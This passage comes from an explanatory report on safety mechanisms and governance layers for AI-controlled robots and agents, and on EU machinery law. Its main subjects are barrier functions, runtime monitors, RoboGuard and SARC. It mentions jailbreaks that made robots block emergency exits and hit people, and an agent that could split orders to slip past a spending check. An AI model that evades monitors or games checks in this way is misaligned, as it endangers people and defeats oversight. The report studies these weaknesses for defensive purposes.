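At 1.5 metres, the arm must retreat at 0.6 metres per second, but it may be unable to. Its base is bolted to the floor, which limits how far it can fold back, and there may be a shelf behind it. Retreating could also injure someone if the gripper has caught their sleeve. If the arm stands still, it breaks the rule in about 0.3 seconds, when the walking person has covered the remaining half metre.

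Hobbs and colleagues explain that a barrier condition guarantees safety only if, from every state in the safe set, the machine can carry out some command that satisfies it. An arm near a person who is standing still can also fail this requirement. An arm that follows the limit exactly has to slow at $\gamma v$. At 1.5 metres per second and a gain of 2, this is 3 metres per second squared, the maximum braking assumed earlier. A gain of 5 would let the arm come closer before slowing down, but it would then need to brake at 7.5 metres per second squared, more than that maximum. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), an overview of the theory, devotes a section to machines with limited actuators. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) extends the theory to cases where the model of the machine's motion is slightly wrong.

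Neither extension specifies how fast people will walk. An engineer can avoid the retreat by changing the rule to limit only the arm's movement, for instance by requiring the arm to be stationary whenever a person is within one metre. The arm can satisfy this rule if it starts braking early enough, but when it must start depends on the speed she assumes for the person, as does the protective distance in ISO/TS 15066.

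### Isolating the neural network

All of these software mechanisms need protection from the controller they are meant to restrain. If the monitor and the neural network run on the same computer, a fault or break-in on the network's side could slow the monitor down or change its limits. Running them on separate computers avoids much of this problem but adds cost, weight and power consumption.

Nesti and colleagues ran the neural network and the monitor on one computer. They separated the two with a hypervisor, a program that runs directly on the hardware and divides a computer into virtual machines, each with its own processors, memory and connections. One virtual machine ran the network on Linux, and the other ran the monitor and the backup controller. Only the second virtual machine could send commands to the motors, so the network's commands had to pass through it.

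The researchers first tested the design on a motor-driven arm with a pendulum balanced upright at its end, which falls over within moments if the controller makes a mistake. The monitor calculated an instability index, which is near 0 when the pendulum is balanced and reaches 1 at the edge of the region from which the backup is guaranteed to recover. The backup took over when the index reached 1 and returned control to the network once the index fell below 0.1. The monitor also checked whether the network's commands were arriving on time. When the researchers pushed the pendulum hard, the network began to lose control and the backup steadied the pendulum.

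The pendulum needed a new command every 4 milliseconds. In 10,000 measurements, the round trip from the safe side to the network, including the network's calculation, took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds. The slowest trip beat the deadline by only about 0.02 milliseconds, and a future trip could take longer, so the check for late commands is essential.

In the second test, a rover with a top speed of about 3 metres per second drove itself along a corridor. The safe side measured distances with a laser scanner and divided the space near the rover into three zones. It limited the speed to 1.5 metres per second in the outer zone and 1 metre per second in the middle one. In the inner zone it stopped the rover until a person allowed it to continue. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the safe side triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds, the time the scanner needs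 for one reading. The hypervisor added almost nothing to this delay, since more than 99% of the messages between the two sides made the round trip in 10 microseconds or less.

The researchers also simulated an attack by doubling the network's speed commands. The safe side reduced the commands when the rover came near the walls, and the rover finished the course without a collision. The researchers acknowledge that this simulation might not count as a proper cyberattack. Nobody tried to break out of the network's virtual machine, which would have been a harder test of the isolation.

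The rover's design falls short of Anderson's conditions because its safe side ran a reduced version of Linux along with ROS 2, a widely used robotics framework. Linux is far larger than the operating system that Anderson's panel thought too big to verify. The pendulum's safe side came closer to meeting the conditions because it ran a small operating system designed for precise timing. However, its monitor skipped the prediction step and checked only the present state. Nesti and colleagues explain that time and computing power were limited, that their estimate of the recoverable region was very cautious, and that the omission never caused a problem in their experiments. Three of the seven authors hold shares in the company that makes the hypervisor, so an independent test would be valuable.

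### Comparing the mechanisms

The table compares the four mechanisms. The response times cover only the decision, and the machine then needs more time to slow down.

| Mechanism | What people have to trust | Time to respond | Lost performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interlock | Switch, wiring, relay and brakes | Switching time of the relay | A full stop every time |
| Runtime assurance | Sensors, monitor, backup, and the estimate of what the backup can recover from | One monitoring cycle, which was 2 ms for the pendulum and 100 ms for the rover | Abrupt interventions, and more of them if the safe set is cautious |
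| Shield | Sensors, the written rule, and the model of the surroundings | One decision step, which is a second for the water tank | Actions that are dangerous only in the model's worst case |
| Control barrier function | Sensors, the model of motion, actuator limits, and assumptions about people | One control cycle, with an optimisation problem to solve in each | Small changes to commands, which may begin early |

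Each increase in flexibility adds something people have to trust. An engineer can check a gate switch by opening the gate, but can check the assumed walking speed only by studying how people behave in that warehouse.

The performance costs are harder to rank. Control barrier functions have a reputation for interfering as little as possible, but this depends on the gain. Suppose the arm moves at 1.5 metres per second towards a person who is standing still. With a gain of 2, the barrier function starts to slow it at 1.75 metres, whereas a Simplex monitor could wait until 1.375 metres and then brake at full strength. The barrier function gives a smoother stop, and Simplex gives the arm more room to work at full speed. Hobbs and colleagues note that abrupt switching can wear out actuators and be unpleasant for passengers, while the smoother method generally needs more computing power. (Engineers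 can also build the braking distance into the barrier function, which would remove some of this difference.)

False alarms are another drawback, and how many a firm should tolerate depends on the machine. For lift doors, Hobbs and colleagues consider it much worse to miss a person in the doorway than to stop for nobody, since people can usually take the stairs. The rover's designers, by contrast, made the zones at its sides small to avoid many needless stops in a corridor two metres wide. They considered this acceptable because the network could command no more than 1 metre per second in normal operation, but the attack they simulated removed that limit.

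A machine can use several mechanisms at once. A robot arm might have a barrier function that adjusts the arm's speed hundreds of times a second, a Simplex monitor that brakes if the barrier function fails, and a gate interlock that works even if all the software has crashed.

### Adding a check to an old machine

Many machines in use today came without these software mechanisms. Anderson thought a system has little chance of becoming secure unless its designers build security in from the start. Anderson's panel was writing about shared computers, but a firm that owns a fifteen-year-old robot arm would face similar problems.

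A robot arm's controller may run software that the manufacturer doesn't let customers change. If the controller accepts a list of target positions and calculates the speeds and motor currents itself, a new check could inspect the target positions. It couldn't slow a movement that the controller had already started, so a barrier function couldn't be used.

The check must also fit within the controller's cycle. If the controller has to send a command every 4 milliseconds and its own calculations take 3.5, a check that needs 1 millisecond doesn't fit. Lengthening the cycle could make the arm shake or miss its targets, because the manufacturer tuned the arm for the shorter one. Nesti and colleagues had to plan carefully for such delays even though they designed their system from scratch. Assigning the rover's processors and ports to the two virtual machines also took several attempts. Similar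 constraints affect aviation. Hobbs and colleagues explain that designers who want a safety mechanism to work on older aircraft may choose simple manoeuvres, such as climbing or turning at a fixed rate.

Commands can also bypass the new check. For example, the firm might place it on the cable between the planning computer and the controller, but the handheld controller and the maintenance port connect after that point. To find every such route, the firm needs wiring diagrams and software documentation that the manufacturer may no longer have.

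Anderson is too pessimistic about this arm, because all of its movement depends on one power supply. A firm can add a scanner and a relay to that supply without the manufacturer's help, and the relay will stop the arm however a command reached it. The drawback is that the arm stops completely whenever somebody comes near, while a newer arm would only slow down. This solution also works only if stopping is safe. On an old delivery drone, the same relay would block every unsafe command but make the drone fall.

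## What have tests of governance layers for AI agents and robots found?

A governance layer is software that sits between an AI agent and the machine or tools the agent uses. It covers more than a relay or a control barrier function, which enforces a few physical limits. It can check whether the agent has permission to act, ask a person for approval, monitor the action while it happens and keep records for an auditor. Researchers have recently tested several such layers, mostly in simulation. The layers blocked most or all of the forbidden actions, but many of the results follow directly from how the researchers set up the tests.

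### Six parts between the agent and the robot

In the governance layer that Qin and colleagues proposed in April 2026, each robot skill is packaged with a machine-readable description. The description for grasping an object lists the conditions that must hold (the object is visible and the arm is ready), the permission the agent needs, the risk level, and how to undo the action (release the object and retract the arm).

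The agent can only request a skill, and six components handle the request. An admission check determines whether the skill exists and whether the agent may use it in the current setting. A policy guard then checks values such as force and speed and can lower them. While the robot moves, a watcher compares its sensor readings with the rules. If something goes wrong, a recovery manager chooses a response, such as trying again or returning to an earlier safe position. The other two components let people approve or stop actions, and record what happened.

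The researchers tested the layer on a simulated robot arm with a mobile base. They ran 1,000 randomised trials in five batches of 200, each with a different random seed. In half the trials, the agent requested an action it wasn't permitted to take, such as entering a forbidden zone. In the other half, a problem arose after a permitted action had begun, such as the arm using too much force or a person coming close.

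They compared the full layer with five simpler systems. One imitates AutoRT, which screens a robot's tasks against a written "robot constitution". Another imitates RoboGuard, a safety system for robots controlled by language models (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025, *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*).

| System | Unauthorised actions intercepted | Violations detected during execution | Unsafe continuation | Successful recovery |
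|---|---|---|---|---|
| No governance layer | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33.4% |
| Fixed rules, checked beforehand | 59.5% | 0% | 100% | 46.0% |
| Safety checks inside each skill | 59.5% | 35.1% | 64.9% | 58.0% |
| AutoRT-style filter | 96.2% | 0% | 100% | 32.0% |
| RoboGuard-style filter | 96.2% | 0% | 100% | 38.3% |
| Full governance layer | 96.2% | 61.3% | 22.2% | 90.7% |

The first measure is the share of forbidden requests that the system stopped before the robot acted. The second is the share of later problems that the system noticed. Unsafe continuation is the share of those problems after which the robot carried on. Recovery covers a separate set of failures, such as a missed grasp or a blocked path.

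Three systems tie at 96.2% because they check requests with the same admission and policy rules. The RoboGuard-style filter adds a second check with force and speed limits 10–15% stricter, but this made no difference on this measure. In place of that check, the real RoboGuard uses a language model to apply general rules to the robot's surroundings. The tie therefore doesn't show that the published systems filter equally well.

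The two filters also detected nothing during execution because they have no component that monitors it. Qin and colleagues got the same result when they removed the monitoring component from their own layer. Removing the recovery manager cut successful recovery from 93.0% to 31.1%. These comparisons confirm that each component does a job the others don't, but they don't measure how well any component would do it on a real robot.

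The layer let through 17 of 507 unauthorised actions and refused none of the permitted ones. The researchers attribute the absence of false refusals to the clear distinction between permitted and forbidden actions in the simulation, and they expect the layer to refuse some permitted actions in real use.

### Where the 61.3% comes from

When a violation occurred in this test, the program counted it as detected with a preset probability, called the sensitivity, so the watcher did not have to recognise a person in a camera image. The researchers used four profiles for different settings, with sensitivities of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. These average 0.6, so a detection rate of about 60% mostly reflects the test's assumptions.

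Qin and colleagues acknowledge that this could look circular, so they varied the sensitivity from 0 to 1 and measured the effect. The last column below is 100% minus the sum of the other two results.

| Sensitivity | Violations detected | Unsafe continuation | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 79.6% | 20.4% |
| 0.4 | 31.8% | 47.8% | 20.4% |
| 0.6 | 46.9% | 32.7% | 20.4% |
| 0.8 | 77.8% | 18.6% | 3.6% |
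| 1.0 | 96.4% | 0% | 3.6% |

Detection and continuation both improve as the sensitivity rises, although the researchers describe a trade-off between them. The actual drawback of a sensitive watcher is false alarms, which stop the robot for no reason. The sweep's results don't include a false-alarm rate, so a firm can't use them to choose a sensitivity.

Judging by the last column, the count of unsafe continuations behind the headline result probably leaves out most of the people whom the watcher was set to ignore. At a sensitivity of 0, the watcher detects nothing, so every violation should lead to an unsafe continuation, but only 79.6% do. The unexplained share falls by 16.8 percentage points between sensitivities of 0.6 and 0.8. The watcher responds to people nearby only above 0.7, and people coming close make up 16.7% of violations.

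The 22.2% in the main test seems to have the same gap. It and the 61.3% of violations detected add up to only 83.5%, while the same two figures add up to 100% for every comparison system. If the researchers had counted every undetected violation as an unsafe continuation, the full layer's figure would have been 38.7%, which is still much better than the alternatives.

The most worrying result for the warehouse arm is the 24.8% detection rate for people coming close. Only the profile for spaces shared with people responds to them. If a firm set the arm to a profile for an area without people, the layer would ignore a worker who stepped in to clear a jam. The researchers call this a calibration challenge.

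The layer also blocked every risky request that lacked human approval, but the program simulated the human approvals at random, so this tests only the blocking mechanism and not human judgement. The pre-execution checks took less than a microsecond in 99% of cases. The researchers expect communication between programs on a real robot to add 100 to 500 microseconds per call, which is still less than the 1 to 10 milliseconds that a robot arm's control cycle typically takes.

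### From a legal duty to a purchase order

*SARC* (Besanson, 2026) describes how to turn legal obligations into runtime checks for AI agents. Each obligation becomes a declared constraint that records its source, class and predicate, where the software checks it, and how the software responds. Hard constraints must never be broken, soft constraints may be broken with a stated penalty, and escalation constraints pass the decision to a person.

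The software can act on a constraint at four points. A gate checks the action before it starts, a monitor follows it while it runs, and an auditor component examines the result. A router sends cases to a person when one of the other three requires it. The auditor can prevent the next action but not the one it examines, so hard constraints belong at the gate, or at the monitor if the action unfolds gradually.

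Besanson's main example is Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires that people can disregard or override a system's output. For an AI agent that buys supplies, this becomes a rule that any order of €50,000 or more must wait for human approval:

$$\text{tool} = \text{create purchase order} \;\wedge\; \text{amount} \ge 50{,}000.$$

If nobody decides within 600 seconds, the software rejects the order. The Act contains neither number. In the example, the firm chooses both after consulting its lawyers and the managers responsible. Besanson accepts that lawyers may dispute the interpretation.

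The deadline turns part of human oversight into something a firm can measure. The test assumes two reviewers who take six minutes per case on average, with review times that follow an exponential distribution. On that assumption, the share of reviews that take longer than ten minutes is

$$e^{-600/360} \approx 19\%.$$

The software would refuse those orders even if a reviewer started on each one immediately. Besanson's test for whether escalation is fast enough compares the deadline only with the time an order waits for a reviewer, so it leaves out this delay. A late refusal is tolerable for office supplies, but no reviewer could respond in time when the warehouse arm is about to hit someone. SARC recommends a hard constraint in such cases.

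### What happened when the checks made mistakes

The SARC test simulated a purchasing agent, not a physical system. The agent placed 1,000 orders in each of 50 runs, and each run used a different seed. The agent's goal was to spend as much as possible, which put it in conflict with three rules. Large orders needed approval, new suppliers needed a review, and spending had to slow down once it reached €475,000 in 24 hours.

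When the firm only audited orders afterwards, an average of 26.8 large orders per run went through without approval. A filter on the agent's text output reduced this to 19.4. SARC reduced it to zero, but so did two simpler systems, one with fixed rules in the workflow software and the other with a general-purpose policy engine.

SARC did much better on the spending limit, with 98.8 breaches per run compared with 937.1 for the policy engine. Besanson cautions against crediting SARC itself for this. Only SARC had a response that slowed spending in the test, and a policy engine with the same response would probably have done about as well. As with the robot filters, the difference came from a component the researcher left out of the comparison system.

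The zero for large orders also depended on perfect checks. Besanson repeated the test with two kinds of error. Sometimes the predicate failed to recognise a violation, and sometimes the enforcement itself failed, for example because an order bypassed the check. With both error rates at 1%, an average of 0.46 violations per run got through. When the predicate missed 10% of violations and enforcement failed 5% of the time, the average rose to 3.66. Simple multiplication gives nearly the same answer:

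$$26.8 \times \big[1 - (1 - 0.10)(1 - 0.05)\big] \approx 3.9.$$

According to the formula, the remaining violations depend both on errors in the checks and on how often the agent has an opportunity to break the rule, although Besanson concludes that they depend on the errors and not on the opportunities. If the agent attempted twice as many large orders and the error rates stayed the same, about twice as many would get through.

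The simulation also spreads the errors randomly over the orders, but real errors may follow a pattern. An agent that earns rewards for spending might learn to split an €80,000 order into two of €40,000, and the predicate would miss every such purchase. For the warehouse arm, a scanner with a blind spot behind a pillar would fail every time a worker stood there, even if it detected 99% of people elsewhere.

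### An audit trail that a program can check

SARC's records may be more useful than its test results. For each action, the software records which constraints it checked, the results, how it responded and on whose authority the agent acted. A separate program can then compare these records with the declared constraints to find missed checks, checks made at the wrong point, responses that differ from the declared ones, and actions that nobody authorised. The program doesn't need access to the AI model, and its running time grows in proportion to the number of actions multiplied by the number of constraints. It found no discrepancies in SARC's 50 runs.

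With such records, an auditor could confirm that the arm's software had checked the speed limit before every one of a million movements, instead of reading a small sample of the log. But the comparison covers only recorded actions. The log might omit a movement that a technician commanded through the handheld controller, so the auditor would still need to inspect the wiring. Besanson also says that a system with perfect records can still break the law, because the predicate may misstate the legal duty.

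*Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (Sharma, 2026) describes the same weakness in a different design, which prevents a language model from generating commands outside a permitted format. A harmful command that fits the format would still go through and be logged as compliant. Sharma supports the design with model checking, in which a program explores every state that a simplified mathematical model can reach. The check found no violations in 324 distinct states. This is good evidence about the logic of the simplified model, but Sharma leaves tests on production hardware for later.

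### RoboGuard on a real robot

Whether an action is dangerous can depend on what is around the robot. Fixed predicates handle this problem badly, and RoboGuard addresses it. For example, parking in front of a door is usually harmless, but not if the door is an emergency exit. Ravichandran and colleagues cite earlier work that used jailbreaking (writing prompts that get around a language model's safety training) to make commercial robots block emergency exits and collide with people.

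RoboGuard works in two stages. The system's designer first writes general rules, such as "do not harm humans". A language model reads these rules together with a map of places and objects that the robot keeps up to date, and produces specific constraints in temporal logic. If the map shows a person in region 3, for example, the constraint might be

$$G\,\neg\,\text{goto(region 3)},$$

which means that the robot must never drive to region 3. This language model doesn't receive the user's instructions, so a jailbreak aimed at the robot's planner doesn't reach it. In the second stage, an ordinary program goes through the planner's proposed actions one by one and checks them against the constraints. If the plan breaks a constraint, the program replaces it with a safe one.

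The researchers tested RoboGuard in simulation and on a Clearpath Jackal, a wheeled robot, with GPT-4o as the planner. The test environments were an office building and the grounds of an office park. Under jailbreaking attacks, the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out fell from 92.3% to under 2.5%, and the researchers report no loss of performance on safe plans. The 92.3% figure probably reflects GPT-4o, now an old model, more than robots in general.

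The paper also proves that the second stage always produces a safe plan, but "safe" here means only that the plan satisfies the constraints from the first stage. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that real safety depends on whether those constraints match what the designer meant. It also depends on the map, because if the robot's mapping software misses a person, the language model lacks the information it needs to keep the robot out of that region.

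Besanson argues against runtime checks that call another language model, because they are slow and share the unpredictability they are meant to limit. A large neural network also fails Anderson's requirement that a check be small enough to test completely. RoboGuard limits this problem by using the language model only to write constraints, which an engineer can read and a simple program applies. Because the model writes the constraints, nobody has to list every emergency exit in advance.

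RoboGuard also checks plans rather than motor commands. A rule about which regions the robot may enter doesn't limit its speed or ensure that it brakes in time, so the robot would still need something like runtime assurance. A failure rate of up to 2.5% under attack would also be far higher than safety standards permit for the only safeguard between a machine and a person.

### Twelve robots in a simulated factory

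When several robots work together, actions that are harmless separately can conflict. Two robots might both claim the same workstation, or one might start assembling a product before another has delivered the parts. *Verification-Gated Agentic Mission-State Governance for Intelligent Industrial Multi-Robot Systems* (Tang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a layer that keeps a shared record of tasks, robots and reserved equipment. AI modules can propose changes to the plan, but the layer accepts a change only if it passes a fixed set of checks. These cover the order of tasks, each robot's abilities and remaining energy, timing, reserved equipment and work already under way.

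The researchers simulated a factory with 12 robots and 72 tasks. In five runs, their system completed every task without accepting an invalid assignment. Two published planning methods, which the researchers rebuilt for the simulation, also completed the tasks but averaged 200.4 and 132.6 invalid assignments per run. The researchers also simulated larger construction projects at two sizes, with 30 runs at each size. The full system completed 92.1% of the tasks at one size and 89.8% at the other, again with no invalid assignments.

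Part of this result was certain in advance, because Tang and colleagues prove that an accepted change can't break the rules it was checked against if the shared record is accurate. The simulation leaves out most of what would make the record inaccurate, including faulty motors, errors in a robot's estimate of its own position, false detections and poor wireless connections. The researchers state these limits and say the layer does not replace collision avoidance.

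With the checks switched off in the smaller construction project, the system accepted an average of 26.7 invalid assignments per run, but its completion score, even after a penalty for violations, fell only from 92.1% to 90.2%. A manager who looked only at completed work could easily miss the difference. The checks also took time. In the larger project, the full system needed an average of 316 seconds of computing per run, while the simpler planners needed about 1.3 seconds.

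### Rules, sensors and physical trials

The table compares the four designs that the researchers tested by running them.

| Study | Source of the rules | Information the layer received | Physical trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | The researchers | Simulated events, detected with preset probabilities | None |
| Besanson | The researcher, with one example based on Article 14 | Exact order data, with random errors in one test | None |
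| Ravichandran and colleagues | General rules from the designer, made specific by a language model | The robot's own map | Wheeled robot |
| Tang and colleagues | The researchers | A shared record, assumed to be accurate | None |

Each team tested its own design. Qin and colleagues' comparison with RoboGuard isn't an independent replication, because they rebuilt the system and replaced its most distinctive part. Qin's team and Besanson have published their code, so anyone can rerun the simulations. A rerun could reveal programming mistakes, but it would use the same assumed detection rates and rules.

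None of these tests measured whether the rules captured a legal duty. As with the traffic rules, measuring that would require cases that lawyers had already judged and, ideally, a separate team to build the layer.

The simulations are most useful for finding gaps in a design without putting anyone at risk. They show that a filter can't respond to a person who arrives after the robot has started moving, and that a profile for an empty room can make a watcher ignore people. But the percentages don't apply to a real machine, because the simulations replace the hardest part, sensing what is happening, with a preset probability or accurate data.

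Physical tests of simpler mechanisms cover more of what can go wrong. When researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover described earlier, the scanner, the software and the brakes all had to work. To get comparable evidence for a governance layer on the warehouse arm, a firm would have to move test dummies towards the arm from many directions, with some tests in poor light and some with a dirty scanner, and measure how far away each dummy was when the arm stopped.

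## What happened when laws and manufacturers put limits into machines?

Researchers have tested governance layers for AI agents mostly in simulation, but legislators and manufacturers have been putting simpler limits into real machines for decades. European law requires such limits in factory equipment, and cars, drones and fighter aircraft also have them. These cases show who chooses a limit and who can switch it off. A few also provide evidence about whether the limit prevents accidents.

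### Stops, gates and maintenance modes

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), or the Machinery Regulation, sets safety requirements for machines that firms sell or start using in the EU, including the warehouse arm. It replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe.

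The regulation ranks the ways of reducing a risk. A manufacturer must first eliminate the hazard through design, or minimise it if that is impossible. It must then add protective measures against the remaining risk, and only after that tell users about any risk that is left. A warning in the manual therefore can't replace a guard that the manufacturer could have fitted. This ranking is close to the argument for architectural constraints, and it applies even to machines without AI.

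Annex III requires every machine to have a control that brings it safely to a complete stop and takes priority over the start controls. Once the machine has stopped, power to its actuators must be cut off. If the work requires the motors to stay powered, the control system must monitor and maintain the standstill.

Switching off the power can create a new danger, and the annex also requires that the machine not drop anything it is holding. Suppose the arm lifts parcels by suction from an electric pump. A stop that cuts the pump's power could drop a parcel on the worker the stop was meant to protect. The designer might choose a gripper held shut by a spring, or give the pump its own power supply.

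Most machines also need at least one emergency stop. People must be able to see it clearly and reach it quickly, and it must work in every operating mode. It must halt the dangerous process as fast as possible without creating additional risks. The stop command must last until someone deliberately releases the button, and releasing it must not restart the machine. The annex exempts hand-held machines and those for which an emergency stop would not lessen the risk. It also classes emergency stops as a backup to other safeguards, so an emergency stop alone would not make the arm lawful.

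Guards must "not be easy to by-pass or render non-operational", although some workers find ways to defeat them. A fixed guard must be removable only with tools. A movable guard, such as the gate in the arm's fence, needs an interlock that stops the machine when the gate opens and keeps it from starting until the gate closes. If part of the interlock fails or is missing, the machine must stop or stay stopped.

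The gate must also lock if a worker could reach the danger before it has passed. The arm in the earlier example needed half a second to stop, and a worker walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.8 metres in that time. If the arm can reach within 0.8 metres of the gate, an interlock is not enough, and the gate has to stay locked until the arm is still.

Technicians sometimes have to run a machine with a guard open. The annex allows a special mode for this if it meets four conditions:

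- It disables all other modes.
- Dangerous movements happen only while the technician keeps holding a control.
- They happen only in conditions that reduce the risk.
- Nobody can trigger them by acting on the machine's sensors, deliberately or by accident.

If the designer can't meet all four conditions, other measures must make the area safe. A maintenance mode that only suspended the arm's speed limit would not meet the conditions.

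Few of these requirements contain a number. Phrases such as "as quickly as possible" and "adequate distance" still have to be converted into numbers, as ISO's formula does for protective distance. Under the annex, a manufacturer that cannot meet every objective with current technology must come as close as it can.

### Machines that change their own behaviour

Some of the control system requirements in Section 1.2.1 of Annex III apply to every machine. Hardware faults and logic errors must not lead to hazardous situations, and where appropriate the system must withstand reasonably foreseeable attacks. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. After that, neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.

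Under this rule, the arm's model could not learn to shorten the protective distance to move more parcels per hour. Another section requires manufacturers to protect safety-critical software and data against corruption, and the machine to collect evidence of any intervention in its software. Together these requirements come close to Anderson's demand for a check that nobody can tamper with, though the law requires only that the software and data be "adequately protected".

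The section adds three requirements for machines "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying levels of autonomy. Their control systems must not cause the machine to take "actions beyond its defined task and movement space". The systems must also allow the recording of data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems, and the data must remain available for a year. People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.

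A movement space is easy to turn into a predicate. If $M$ is the set of permitted positions and $p(t)$ is the position of the gripper, the rule in temporal logic is

$$G\,(p(t) \in M).$$

This is a safety property, and the manufacturer can enforce it with a monitor that brakes in time or with metal stops on the joints. A full version would cover every part of the arm as well as the gripper.

A task space is much harder to define. If the arm puts a leaking can of solvent beside a heater, that action is outside the task "move parcels from the bin to the conveyor" but inside the task "pick up objects and put them down within reach". The annex requires the manufacturer to determine the machine's limits, including its intended use and foreseeable misuse, so the manufacturer seems to choose the definition. A general-purpose robot with a very broad task could comply with this rule and still have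 much freedom to do harm, though the other requirements would also apply.

The section also requires a result without specifying the mechanism. A manufacturer's argument that training alone keeps its model inside the permitted space would be hard to reconcile with the duty to prevent errors in the logic from causing hazards, because nobody can rule out errors in a large neural network.

It is also unclear which machines are "self-evolving", because the regulation doesn't define the term in either its main list of definitions or the one in Annex III. A model that keeps learning in the warehouse surely qualifies. A model that the manufacturer trained once and then froze is a borderline case, since its behaviour changes only when someone installs an update. If the term excludes frozen models, the three extra duties would not apply to many AI-controlled machines, though the general ones still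 would.

### How AI in machinery left the AI Act

The original AI Act put machinery in a group of products whose high-risk AI would have to meet the Act's full requirements. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to a second group on 27 July 2026. Under the amended text, given in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), little of the Act applies to this group, mainly the rule for classifying a system as high-risk, a new article on testing in real conditions, and the Act's closing provisions. The articles on risk management, data, documentation, logging and human oversight will not apply directly to the arm's manufacturer.

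The European Commission must write replacements as delegated acts, which are detailed rules it makes under powers from the European Parliament and the Council, the body of member-state governments. These acts will add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation and must apply by 2 August 2028. Parliament or the Council can block an act by objecting within two months, or four if either asks for an extension.

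The new requirements must reflect all the AI Act's design requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14 on human oversight. They must also reflect four articles on the provider's duties, covering quality management, keeping logs, monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. Annex III now deals mostly with how a machine is designed, but the Commission will have to add organisational duties that cannot be built into the machine.

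Until AI standards exist under the Machinery Regulation, authorities must presume that a high-risk AI system complies with the annex's requirements for such systems if it meets the relevant AI Act standards.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also changed the definition of a safety component. AI in a machine often counts as high-risk only if it is a safety component. The new definition excludes AI that firms use solely for automation, convenience or better performance, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A recital, or explanatory paragraph, adds that the provider determines the system's intended purpose.

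Software that recognises people and stops the arm is plainly a safety component. The model that selects parcels is harder to classify, because its purpose is automation but a mistake could send the arm into a worker. If a separate scanner and relay would stop the arm anyway, the manufacturer could argue that the model's failure endangers nobody. If regulators accepted this argument, a good architectural constraint would take the model out of the high-risk category and free the manufacturer from the duties about training data and documentation. That would reward manufacturers for building constraints, but nobody would have to examine the model closely, even for harms that a scanner can't detect.

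### Simplification or deregulation?

Caroli (2026), in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, reports that the negotiations came close to exempting all the regulated product sectors, including toys and medical devices. Parliament wanted this exemption, arguing that existing law already covered those sectors thoroughly. Most member states had little sympathy for the idea, but the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, lobbied for it personally, and France and Italy came to support Germany's position. Talks failed once before the negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026 that exempted only machinery, one of the twelve sectors.

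Supporters object to regulating the same machine twice. VDMA, the German machinery industry association, insisted on moving at least the Machinery Regulation to the second group and warned that a halfway solution could create more confusion than leaving the law unchanged. In *AI omnibus* (2026), the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE welcomed the end of double conformity assessment, in which a firm must show twice that its product meets the law. It estimated that this would save a typical small or medium-sized firm up to €600,000 in the first year.

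That figure is an upper limit from a group that campaigned for the change, and it depends on how much work firms would actually have done twice. According to the omnibus's own recitals, the AI Act already allowed manufacturers to include the Act's risk and quality checks in the systems they run under product law.

The critics included ten member states. tportal's *Njemačka želi ublažiti AI pravila u EU-u, deset država upozorava na deregulaciju*, a Croatian report based on Politico's coverage, lists six governments that thought Germany's plan for several sectors would lead to deregulation and four more that supported them. TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, expects different requirements, procedures and deadlines to create more bureaucracy for firms. It also fears that work on AI standards for machines will slow down because they lack a legal basis. Its members earn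 money from testing, so they too have an interest in the outcome.

In Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, the European Trade Union Confederation imagines a forklift whose AI should brake before a collision but fails to recognise a colleague who steps out from behind some boxes. In this scenario, no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. The confederation argues that the Machinery Regulation has no AI-specific duties equivalent to those of the AI Act, and that workers face two years of uncertainty.

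The first claim is largely right, but section 1.2.1 weakens it. The annex has no rules on training data or bias, but it limits what self-evolving machines may do and requires them to record safety-related decisions. If the forklift's AI counts as self-evolving, such a record should exist. The driver might still not be able to read it, because the annex requires the data "exclusively" to demonstrate compliance when a national authority makes a reasoned request.

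The two-year gap exists mainly because the same omnibus postponed the AI Act's requirements for AI in all regulated products to 2 August 2028. The forklift's manufacturer would have had until then even if machinery had not been moved. But if the Commission is late or leaves something out, a forklift would have only the machinery rules that exist today, whereas a medical device would come under the AI Act automatically on that date. The unions' demand for a timetable and interim milestones is therefore reasonable.

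### Article 14 and the red button

The Commission will find some parts of Article 14 easier than others. Annex III already covers the stop button in more detail than Article 14 does, specifying what the button overrides, how long the command lasts and what happens on release. It also gives manufacturers less choice, because they have to fit the emergency stop unless an exemption applies and can't leave it to the deployer.

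The two laws also give the button different roles. Article 14 makes stopping the system one of the overseer's main powers, while machinery law treats the emergency stop as a backup for when other safeguards have failed or were not enough.

Annex III does less to address the rest of Article 14, such as understanding the system's limits and resisting automation bias. Its section on ergonomics contains two relevant duties, though neither ensures that a supervisor will notice when the machine is wrong. Designers must avoid monitoring tasks that require lengthy concentration, which is a reason not to employ someone to watch the arm all day. Where relevant, they must also adapt self-evolving machines to communicate what they are about to do, and why, in a way that operators can understand. A projector that marks the arm's next path on the floor might satisfy this second duty.

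The Machinery Regulation does not apply to motor vehicles, most aircraft or machines designed for military use. Stopping immediately can be dangerous for any of them, and their limits have developed separately.

### Ten seconds to take over a car

UN Regulation 157 sets conditions for automated lane keeping, in which a car steers, accelerates and brakes by itself and the driver may do something else. The first version, which took effect in January 2021, allowed it only at speeds of up to 60 km/h and only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. An amendment two years later raised the maximum to 130 km/h and permitted lane changes.

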